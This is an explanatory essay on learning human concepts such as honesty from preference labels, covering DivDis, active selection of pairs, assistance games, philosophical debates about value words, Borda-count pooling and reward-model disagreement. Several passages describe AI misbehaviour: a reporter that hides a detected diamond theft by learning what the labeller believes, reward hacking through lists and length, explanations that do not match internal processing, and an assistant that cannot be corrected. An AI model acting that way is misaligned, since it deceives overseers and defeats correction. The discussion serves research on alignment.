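The DivDis paper gives the example of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could sort them perfectly by animal or by background. DivDis trains a single network with several outputs, called heads, each trained to label these photographs correctly. It also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions about unlabelled photographs from a new setting, some of which show cows on sand. One head can then become an animal classifier and another a background classifier. The label on one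 photograph of a cow on sand shows which head to use.

Lee and colleagues ask for independence rather than disagreement because a head could disagree with another on every photograph by using the same feature and giving the opposite answer. They therefore minimise mutual information, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. If each head predicts "cow" half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit when they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they agree on a random half of the photographs.

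In one test, the labelled images showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, was 34.8% for two separately trained networks and 82.4% for DivDis. DivDis also did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

DivDis depends on the unlabelled images to show which features can occur separately. Armstrong makes a similar point about pictures of one digit above another, where the training pictures show only a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also sort the pictures. A zero above a one among the unlabelled pictures would be evidence that the top and bottom digits are the features to separate. For comparisons, a developer could use unlabelled pairs from the current language model, which are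 easy to generate. These pairs would help with the vault only if some of them involved a fake.

These methods also still depend on the learner's inductive bias. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) finds that methods of this kind are sensitive to the network's architecture and pretraining. A network that would never learn honesty on its own may not learn it as a second candidate.

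### Choosing which pairs to show

If one pair in a thousand separates two candidates, a developer who picks pairs at random needs about two thousand labels to get two useful answers. Active learning searches for the useful pairs. *CRED* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over the weights in a reward function and picks the pair expected to reveal the most about them. In the example with honesty and length, a pair on which the candidates agree reveals nothing, while a pair that separates them reveals about 0.53 bits. CRED also varies the surroundings in which the options appear, since two routes may differ in an important way on one map but not on another.

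*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties, pairs of answers with almost the same score. The earlier search for the weight w did the same, since the best question was one whose answer could go either way. But if every candidate scores a pair as a tie, asking about that pair can't distinguish between the candidates.

Hard choices are informative for a similar reason. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If every test result is conclusive, she treats the sick and sends the rest home, however bad she considers each kind of mistake. Suppose instead that the results are unclear, and she treats a patient with a 20% chance of a heart attack but not one with a 10% chance. If she is minimising expected harm, she must consider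 a missed heart attack between four and nine times as bad as a needless treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that such decisions can identify this trade-off to any desired precision, which clear-cut decisions can't do.

Experiments with active selection have had mixed results:

- Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had a robot work out which features its human teacher had conveyed poorly and aim its questions at those. In simulation this beat a standard active method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with people, it also helped to add an explanation that told them which features to attend to.
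- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that active selection often helped when a program supplied error-free labels. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the active methods beat its own random version.
- Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no advantage over random pairs when fine-tuning language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method took about 20 times as long per round.
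- Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data, using an AI judge in place of people. But their best methods looked for pairs with a large expected difference in quality. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised the fine-tuned model's average benchmark score by only 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.127 for one of the new methods.

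The last two results concern how to improve a model's general performance, so they don't count against asking about disputed cases. A pair with one excellent answer and one terrible answer is good for teaching a model to write better, but most sensible concepts would rank it the same way. Oh and colleagues likewise selected pairs with a large difference in the model's own implied scores, not pairs on which rival concepts disagreed. Both teams measured performance on general benchmarks or against a judge. If two concepts differ on one prompt in a thousand, those averages would hardly change if a model learned the wrong one.

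### Pairs that differ in one respect

A developer can write a separating pair instead of searching for one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) use editing to reduce the number of differences between the two answers. They take an answer from the model they want to train, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and have a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, improve it while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.

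For comparison, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same 32,000 prompts from scratch and used those answers as the preferred ones. The preferred answers came from the same strong model in both datasets, but the two answers in each edited pair had more words in common. With the same training objective, the best model trained on edited pairs gained 7.65 points on a test of difficult questions, while the best one trained on unedited pairs lost 1.70. Training on unedited pairs raised the score by 2.45 points when it used the objective that suited them best.

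The edited pairs still differed in more than one way. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement at once. In one example, the original answer miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision corrects the number but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. A developer who wanted to teach honesty would ask for a narrower edit that changed a true statement to a false one and left the length, tone and citations alone. Such pairs would rule out "longer" and "more polite" as the concept behind the labels, but not "believed by the labeller".

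### Assistants that don't know the goal

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant does well by finding out what the person wants, so it has a reason to ask, watch and wait. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with RLHF, which rewards highly rated single responses and so discourages clarifying questions.

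Their assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan ahead. A simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about 26% of the house. With an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, the simulated person still needed 241. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. When the assistant built walls too high and the person removed one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

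Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why the assistant needs a model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs by combining a planning program with recordings of five people. They also sketch a version for chatbots, in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user. But the judge would have to apply the intended concept correctly, and if developers had such a judge for honesty, they could use it to label the comparisons.

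An assistant can also keep the right candidate and still be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes. For the first shape, the only useful next move is to place a block at the side. For the second, a block at the side and a block on top are equally useful. If the robot assumes that the person is just getting on with the job, a block at the side is twice as likely under the first shape as under the second. So if b is the robot's initial probability for the first shape, the new probability is

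2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.3, a block at the side raises it only to 0.46, and the robot finishes the second shape. The robot also finishes the second shape if the person puts the block on top, so someone who wants the first shape has no move that would stop it.

As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat the person's moves as deliberate hints. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear with a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first. They prove that in games of this kind one move is then enough, whatever the robot believed beforehand. Labellers who can only choose between two supplied answers have less opportunity to give hints, which is a reason to let them write or edit answers themselves.

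### Too many candidates or too few

No learner can keep every concept that fits the labels. As Goodman's puzzle shows, for any new pair some of those concepts favour one answer and some favour the other, so the learner would have to ask about every pair. Armstrong accepts that the possible extrapolations are always multiplying but says that the useful ones are not. The learner must therefore use an inductive bias or a developer's judgment to discard most candidates before it asks anything.

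A learner that keeps several candidate concepts open may still discard the right one. Suppose the labeller means honesty, but the learner has discarded it and kept only "believed by the labeller" and "sounds confident". Two well-chosen comparisons could raise the probability of the first to 98.8%, and the learner would stop asking although both candidates are wrong. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game with a fixed list of possible preferences, and results of that kind don't help with a preference that isn't on the list. Ensembles of reward models have a similar weakness when all their members make the same mistake.

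Labels can partly address this problem. If the labeller keeps choosing answers that no candidate predicts, the learner can infer that its list is incomplete, just as labels can rule out a whole hypothesis class. But labels on easy videos would not reveal the gap, because "believed by the labeller" fits them all. Armstrong considers getting the right candidate onto the list harder than choosing it, and calls asking people a "stopgap" for current systems. Armstrong would consider most of the problem solved if a system were unsure whether to make people happy or make videos of happy people.

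### Questions the labeller can't answer

Asking about disputed cases can also make matters worse. A learner that looks for cases where "honest" and "believed by the labeller" disagree will choose the videos with perfect fakes, where the labels match "believed by the labeller". If the learner assumes that the labeller is right 90% of the time, two such labels raise its confidence in the wrong concept from 50% to 98.8%. Random selection would at least keep these labels as rare as the fakes.

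Some researchers try to ask labellers only questions they can answer. *DAPPER* (2025) makes comparisons easier to judge by training robots to behave in ways that people can tell apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests choosing informative labellers as well as informative pairs. Neither approach helps if the fake would fool every available labeller.

The learner could instead ask about the candidate concepts, much as Armstrong's agent showed a person two pictures of success. It might ask the labeller, "If a fake fooled you, should I report what you believed or where the diamond was?" She can answer without being able to spot a fake. But the learner must describe its candidates in words she understands, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may judge a case differently in the abstract than when they face it.

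Another option is to examine how each candidate produces its label. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. The heads gave the same label, but a heat map showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from a single training image, without a separating case. For the vault, someone would have to find out whether a reporter relies on the diamond's location or on a prediction of what the viewer will think, and a heat map of the video would not show that.

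A cautious system can still make use of a disagreement that nobody can settle by watching the video. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards on which human annotators disagree, but in the vault example the labellers would all agree, and the disagreement would be between the two candidate reporters. If one reports that the diamond is gone and the other that it is still there, the developer has reason to suspect a fake even if she doesn't know which reporter is honest, and she can send someone to open the vault. She would get this warning only if training had produced both reporters, and with DivDis that would require unlabelled videos in which the system had detected a fake that people would miss.

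## Whether labellers share one concept with a pattern to learn

Opening the vault settles which answer about the diamond was honest because everyone already agrees on what honesty requires in that case. All the hopeful answers so far rely on this kind of agreement. A limited hypothesis class, a written explanation or a well-chosen question can lead a learner to the intended concept only if the labels come from one concept and the cases it covers share a pattern the learner can detect. Philosophers have raised doubts about both conditions.

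### What an outsider could learn

On one view, value words are easy to learn. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a tribe, the Kumi, who call an act "gopa" if someone kills an outsider in the face of danger, and who celebrate such acts. A visitor who found this repulsive could still learn to apply the word perfectly, because describing the act and praising it are separate steps. Croom uses the example in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* to introduce the position that John McDowell attacked in 1981. If "honest" and "kind" work like "gopa", a reward model only has to track the descriptive part.

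McDowell doubts that the things a value word applies to share a pattern that can be described without value words. In a passage Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell holds that there "may be no way" to group just those things together in value-free terms. One may have to understand the value word itself to see why they belong together. In that case, someone who had only the value-free descriptions would have no basis for applying the word to new cases.

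Croom's example is "courageous". Suppose an outsider decides it means showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps crying babies at a hospital so he can read in peace meets that description but isn't courageous. The outsider could add that the determination must be appropriate, but "appropriate" is a value word.

Honesty is also hard to define in purely descriptive terms. "Speakers say what they believe" is a fairly good description of it, but a salesman can mislead a buyer with only true statements if he leaves out the cracked engine. Actors and poker players say things they don't believe, and nobody calls them dishonest. Whether an omission is dishonest depends on what the listener was entitled to expect, and "entitled" is not a purely descriptive word either.

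Väyrynen separates a weak and a strong version of McDowell's claim. On the weak version, the meaning of a value word doesn't supply a value-free description of the cases it covers, though someone might still discover one, as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. On the strong version, no value-free description unites the cases. Only the strong version would leave a learner without a pattern to learn, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it. McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen also thinks value words are not special in this respect. Cases of pain may have nothing purely physical in common, since creatures with very different bodies might all feel it.

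### Finite examples and new cases

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) start from the observation that our verdict on an act depends heavily on how it is described. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we think it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we think it wrong again.

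Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue against McDowell's kind of view by appealing to how people learn words like "wrong". After a limited number of examples, people can apply "wrong" to acts they have never come across. According to the argument, the best explanation is that the acts share a pattern and that people have learned it, even if they can't state it. Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises this argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

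Cases can follow a pattern without all sharing one feature. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common except that they are games, and that overlapping similarities connect them. Suppose that, of four games, the first two share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No feature belongs to all four, but each has F1, F2 or F3, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count that as a pattern. It differs from the trivial pattern "is the first, second, third or fourth game", which also fits all four but would not help anyone judge whether a fifth activity is a game.

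They add that words apply to things because of how those things are. People who defend abortion but oppose infanticide have to explain the difference, and "it just is different" is no explanation. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently.

If twenty yes-or-no features described every act, there would be 1,048,576 types of act. If the word "kind" applied to a random half of them, someone who had learned the verdicts on 10,000 types would still be guessing about the rest, and two people who had learned from different examples would agree on a new act about half the time. People agree about kindness far more often than that, so either kind acts share a pattern or people share something that makes them apply the word to new acts in the same way.

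McDowell prefers the second explanation. Tsu illustrates it with filial piety, the respect that children owe their parents. Someone who grew up in China may see filial piety in an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his even older parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why the term applies. The acts may have nothing in common except that people who share a way of life group them together.

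This mostly moves the pattern into people's shared responses. Those responses come from people's brains and upbringing, which are finite, so a description of the act and of someone with the right upbringing would be enough to predict the verdict. But the shortest statement of the pattern could be about as long as a description of a human being, and a learner that began with no prior knowledge couldn't learn a pattern that long from any realistic number of comparisons.

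A learner that has read a lot of human writing is in a better position. McDowell's outsider does not have to share the community's admiration for courage. In the passage Croom quotes, McDowell denies only that someone could master the word "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". Anthropologists often make such attempts, and training a language model to predict what people praise and why may have a similar result.

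### Dancy's answer

The moral particularist Jonathan Dancy denies that learning from examples requires a shared pattern. Particularists hold that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles, and that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that an act is considerate is normally a reason to do it, but it gives nobody a reason to wipe the brow of someone who is sweating because he is torturing another person. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy accepts that people may learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must therefore be similar in a way that only a believer in principles can accept.

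People seem to learn many concepts by picking up the features of typical examples, an idea Tsu attributes to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which would be odd if they checked both against a single condition that all birds meet. This evidence isn't decisive, because a condition that can be met in several ways could also take longer to check for a penguin.

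In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy compares moral competence to knowing the word "and". The word joins two statements in many sentences, but not in "two and two make four", or in "And what do you think you are doing?" when a parent finds a child downstairs at midnight. Competent speakers know a range of contributions the word can make, and new ones don't unsettle them. Similarly, an experienced judge knows the kinds of difference that cruelty can make to an act. She has learned from past cases what to look out for, but they don't determine her verdict on the next one.

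Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, reply that this skill also requires a pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), some argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of features mattered and a finite number of conditions determined, in a regular way, when each feature did.

Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Guarini trained a small network on 59 cases in which Jack or Jill kills someone or allows someone to die, with various motives and consequences, and tested it on 267 others. The training data did not indicate which cases were alike, but the network's internal states came to separate permissible from impermissible cases along a single main direction. Guarini argues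 that standards describe this better than Dancy's particularism does. On such a standard, killing always counts against an act, though how much it counts can vary with the other features. An earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, had already questioned whether such networks support Dancy's view. But Guarini's cases combined only two acts with six motives and eight consequences, which leaves little room for a feature to count for an act in one case and against it in another.

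### What the learner should find

The three positions lead to different expectations about a learner that sees only descriptions and labels. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a flexible enough learner should make fewer mistakes as examples accumulate, and eventually do well on unfamiliar kinds of case. Dancy can also expect success, but mostly where new cases resemble old ones, and without the learner arriving at a formula. If the strong version of McDowell's claim is true, more labels will eventually stop helping. The learner will do well on cases close to the labelled ones but fail on new kinds of case that only the point of the word connects to them.

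Success on unfamiliar cases would therefore count against the strong version. It would not settle the dispute between Dancy and the other side, because every trained network computes some function from descriptions to verdicts, and the two sides could disagree about whether to call that function a pattern. Failure is harder to interpret, since too few labels or a badly chosen hypothesis class would also produce it. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned more from refusals with ethical reasoning than from refusals alone. McDowell would expect roughly this result, but so would anyone who thinks that reasons carry extra information.

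A pattern also has to be present in the descriptions the learner receives. Since a perfect fake looks the same on camera as the diamond, a reward model whose only inputs are the video and an answer has to give "It is still there" the same score in both cases. So honesty could have a pattern in the world, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith require, but none in the training data.

### Agreement in every possible case

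Jackson has an argument that a descriptive pattern must exist for any moral word, however messy its cases look. It relies on supervenience, the widely accepted principle that two cases can't differ in value unless they differ in some other way. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take every possible right act and describe it completely, along with its surroundings, without using value words.
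2. Join all these descriptions with "or" to make one enormous predicate, D.
3. Every right act fits D. Anything that fits D has the same complete description as some right act, so by supervenience it is right too.
4. "Right" and D therefore apply to the same acts in every possible case.
5. Predicates that agree in every possible case pick out one property, so being right is the same property as being D.

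Those who think that "triangular" and "trilateral" pick out two properties will reject the last step. Even without it, the first four steps prove that a value-free predicate matches "right" exactly. But *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* reports that both sides of the debate over particularism deny that D is a moral principle, because it contains masses of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. D doesn't help a learner either, because each labelled case reveals only one of its alternatives, and knowing that the others exist doesn't tell the learner what they are.

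Still, if a system somehow gave the right verdict in every possible case, people would seem to need nothing more from it as a value learner. Giving an explanation is also an act, so a system that was right about every possible act would be right about which explanations to give, and about when to change its mind in response to an argument. This seems to answer the worry that the system would lack understanding, for example that an assistant withholding a medical report could tell the patient only that "this act fits D", which is not a reason.

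Real learners never reach that point. Jackson's identity applies only to concepts that agree everywhere, so it doesn't help learners choose between rival concepts.

### Rankings made on the spot

Labellers may also have no definite ranking behind their labels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. Suppose a dying patient wrongly believes that a treatment is working, and a labeller compares an answer that corrects the mistake with one that lets it stand. She values both truth and mercy, but she may never have weighed them against each other in such a case. The labelling tool requires her to choose one answer, but she might have chosen the other if she had started with a different example or if the guidelines had mentioned mercy first. Further labels would then show how she tends to improvise rather than a ranking she already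 had.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. They also criticize developers for confusing judgments about a particular norm with judgments about what is best overall. That distinction limits how far their conclusion applies here, because a labeller can be quite sure that the correction is the more honest answer while having no settled view on which answer is better overall.

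She might also think about it for a week and still refuse to rank them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that recording the two answers as equally good can be a mistake. Suppose someone improves the merciful answer slightly, perhaps by making it clearer. If the original answers had been equal, the improved one would now be better than the honest correction. But the labeller may still have no preference between those two, even though she prefers the improved answer to the original merciful one. In that case, the original answers were not equal, and neither was better. Chang describes such options as "on a par". Other philosophers think they are incomparable, or that "better" is merely vague.

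The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent this relation. Suppose the labeller, when she has to choose, picks the correction over either merciful answer half the time, and picks the improved merciful answer over the original 90% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores put the improved answer about 0.58 above the correction. The reward model then predicts that she will pick the improved answer over the correction 64% of the time, though she has no such preference.

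Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention replacing single scores with intervals. The correction might get the range 1 to 5, the original merciful answer 2 to 3, and the improved one 3.1 to 4.1. If one answer beats another only when its whole range is higher, the improved merciful answer beats the original, and the correction neither beats nor loses to either. These intervals represent her judgments correctly, but a system that must answer the patient still needs a way to choose between the correction and the improved merciful answer.

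### The Specification Trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, turns doubts of this kind into a general argument against relying on any fixed statement of human values, whether it is a reward function, a set of principles or a learned model of preferences. The argument combines three older ideas:

- **Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose.** A label may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system, and the record looks the same each time.
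- **Some values have no common measure.** Spizzirri takes this from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can conflict without there being any correct way to weigh them. Developers can keep a separate score for each value, but when the system acts it has to pick one option. That takes an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a person's decision.
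- **Using the system changes the world that the values were written for.** Developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. It might later produce clear, convincing explanations that do not match its internal processing, and the original training would not settle whether these count as transparent.

Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine each other. For instance, anyone who keeps several separate scores has to assume that the values being scored keep their meaning, which contradicts the last idea. Spizzirri thinks a specification falls into the trap when it stops changing in response to the results of using it. He therefore favours systems whose values go on developing, but leaves open whether anyone can build them.

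The argument about changing meanings is the least convincing part. Most people would probably say that a clear but false explanation was never transparent, and that the training examples hadn't included one. That is the ordinary gap between labelled and unlabelled cases, and the concept may have had a definite answer all along. Spizzirri's other example is an assistant that builds up users' trust until they agree to things they would otherwise refuse, but confidence tricksters got consent that way long before computers existed.

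Berlin's point is harder to answer, but it applies to rankings that weigh different values against each other. It gives no reason to think that "more honest than" lacks a definite extension. People who keep a specification open to revision also still need a standard for telling an improvement from a drift in the labellers' habits.

### Agreement as something people maintain

Some philosophers who apply Wittgenstein's later work to AI would not look for a concept behind the labels. They think people respond differently by default and come to agree through training, custom and group membership, even in arithmetic. In lectures at Cambridge in 1939, Wittgenstein imagined teaching someone to apply a formula to numbers below 100. The teacher might not mind what the student does at the hundredth step, so how far a rule applies is also part of the practice. People could follow the rule strictly below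 100 and do anything after that, though their mathematics would be different from ours.

This is close to Kripke's communal answer, but it leads to practical advice. If alignment means that a machine acts as the people around it expect, developers should pay attention to whatever makes those expectations agree, including the labellers' psychology, the groups they belong to and how they learned to use the words.

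Developers have a reason to be careful with statistics on how often labellers agree. Suppose a company trains its labellers to count every refusal as harmless. They will agree more often about what is "harmless", and a reward model will find a pattern that fits their labels very well, but the pattern will have come from the training session. A second company with different guidelines could get equally high agreement on different verdicts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that such consistency needs an explanation, but it need not be a concept that the labellers had before they were hired.

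### Pooling labellers who disagree

Developers usually pool labels from many people and fit one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that if these people have different rankings, the fitted scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it.

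Suppose the dying patient could get three answers: A corrects the mistake plainly, B hints at the truth, and C says nothing about it. Of the labellers, 51% rank them A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. For every hundred labellers, the points are

- A: 51 × 2 + 49 × 0 = 102
- B: 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149
- C: 51 × 0 + 49 × 1 = 49.

A majority prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. The Borda count nevertheless puts B first.

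A reward model does the same if each pair comes up equally often. Let p(i, j) be the share of labellers who prefer option i to option j. The scores fit the labels best when, for every option i,

the sum over j of σ(r(i) − r(j)) = the sum over j of p(i, j).

The left side is the total share of comparisons the model predicts i will win, and the right side is the total share it actually won. Since σ rises with the difference in score, an option with more actual wins must have a higher score. Here A's winning shares add up to 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, B's to 0.49 + 1 = 1.49, and C's to 0.49. These are the Borda points divided by 100. B's fitted score is about 0.71 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 67% of labellers will pick B over A, but only 49% do.

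The order also depends on which options the developer includes. If she had collected comparisons only between A and B, A would have come out slightly ahead. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, moves B to the top.

B may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But nobody decided to settle the disagreement by Borda count, and the resulting scores don't represent either group's view. More labels from the same mixture of people, pooled this way, would only make the estimate of the compromise more precise. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that the developer can tell from a wide range that labellers may be applying different standards.

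### Clear cases

A learner can still be wrong despite these doubts. Many useful words have undecided cases. Nobody can name the exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but calling a man with a full head of hair bald is a mistake. If 10 out of 100 pairs of answers have no correct ranking, a learner that gets 9 of the other 90 wrong has a 10% error rate on those 90, however anyone ranks the remaining 10.

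The swapped diamond is a clear case. Labellers may disagree about white lies, misleading omissions and comforting a dying patient, but hardly anyone would call a reporter honest if it hid a theft it had detected. A system that has learned the rival concept is therefore wrong about this case, even though "honest" is vague in others.

Developers can often tell a mistake from an undecided case by giving all the labellers the same facts. Those who preferred "It is still there" will change their minds once they see the fake. The labellers who disagreed about the patient could all read the medical records and learn what the patient had asked to be told, and some would probably change their minds too. If the rest still disagreed, more labels would not reveal a hidden answer, and someone, perhaps the patient, would have to decide what the assistant should do.

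## Whether learners given the same comparisons reach the same concept

Most of the answers so far depend on how learners handle cases the labels don't settle. Researchers can study this by keeping the labels fixed and changing the learner, for example its random starting values or its pretraining text. If the learners disagree about new cases, the difference must come from something other than the labels. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the learners may all have learned the same unintended concept.

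### Equal accuracy, different choices

In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues ran a large test of this kind. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting values and the sample of text it read. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same labels, again with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

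On new pairs from the same dataset, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But equally accurate models don't necessarily agree with each other. Two models that each get 30% of pairs wrong may get the same pairs wrong and never disagree, or they may get entirely different pairs wrong and disagree on 60% of all pairs.

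The team then had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies, and at every model size. Some of these disagreements may have been between answers of nearly equal quality, but not all, because reward models from other pretraining runs scored the answers a model chose significantly lower than the model itself did, while those from the same run scored them closer to its own scores. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences that existed before the models were trained on any labels. When the team trained a language model against one of the reward models, the reward models' rankings of its answers diverged further.

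Reward models trained on the same comparisons can score answers differently even when they share almost the whole network. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2B-it, then froze everything except the final layer, which computes the score. They trained ten versions of that layer, each with 2,048 weights, separately on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. The ten scores for a single answer had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred.

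Banerjee and colleagues also found that the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores varied from layer to layer, so the layers differed by more than the harmless constant. This variation could still be fairly harmless, because if one layer's scores were twice another's, the gaps would differ but every ranking would stay the same. The variances alone don't show how often two layers would choose different answers.

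Other results suggest that random seeds affect subtle judgments most. When Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model with five seeds, its overall benchmark score varied by about 0.011, but its score on a measure of subtle preferences varied by 0.072. The training method also matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports training language models on the same political texts with three seeds. With one form of reinforcement learning, a measure of the models' values varied by 0.064 between seeds, but by 0.033 when training on comparisons came first. Seeds may matter here because reinforcement learning uses answers the model generates during training, so models with different seeds receive different rewards even when the texts are the same.

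### Mistakes the learners share

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this on summaries by using reward models to select the best of several candidates. A larger reward model then compared each selected summary with one from the original language model. It rated the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when the selection used a single reward model, 87.3% when it used an average of five with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when it used an average of five with different pretraining seeds.

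Averaging didn't remove the mistakes that all the models shared. When the team trained an assistant against the average of five reward models, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the labelled data. In a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In a third, where the labels concerned factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided getting them wrong.

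Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data. A learner that asks people only about cases on which its candidates disagree can miss these shared errors. For example, an assistant that asked only when these reward models disagreed would not have asked whether people wanted more lists.

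*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared shared habits like these with human judgment. It studied four reward models built on different versions of Gemma and Meta's Llama, all trained on the same collection of comparisons. For each test question, a language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

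On average, the reward models chose the rewritten answer more than 60% of the time, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The conflict rate was more than half for vagueness and technical jargon, but only about 15% for structure, because people also liked structured answers. The people who judged these pairs probably did not supply the training labels, so some of the conflict may reflect differences between labellers.

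The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because those answers were better in other ways. But if a reward model attributes the whole difference to jargon, the best-fitting bonus is ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18 points. Even with this small bonus, a system that always picks the higher score will choose jargon every time the answers are otherwise equal, although labellers only slightly favoured it.

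Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the habits by adding comparisons in which the rewritten answer lost. The conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models scored about the same as before on a general benchmark. Comparisons designed to separate two concepts therefore reduced the conflict, but most of it remained.

### Love, freedom and the base model

Replacing the base model, the language model from which developers build a reward model, is a much bigger change than using a different random seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (January 2026) compared ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 prompts. Half were questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the other half asked about the worst thing. For each prompt, they ranked possible one-word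 answers by the reward model's score.

The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words of agency, which concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills". The Gemma-based models gave relatively high ranks to words of communion, which concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (d = 0.40–0.43). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time. In both families, the ten highest-scoring answers included more communion words than agency words on average (5 versus 0 for Gemma, and 3.67 versus 2.33 for Llama).

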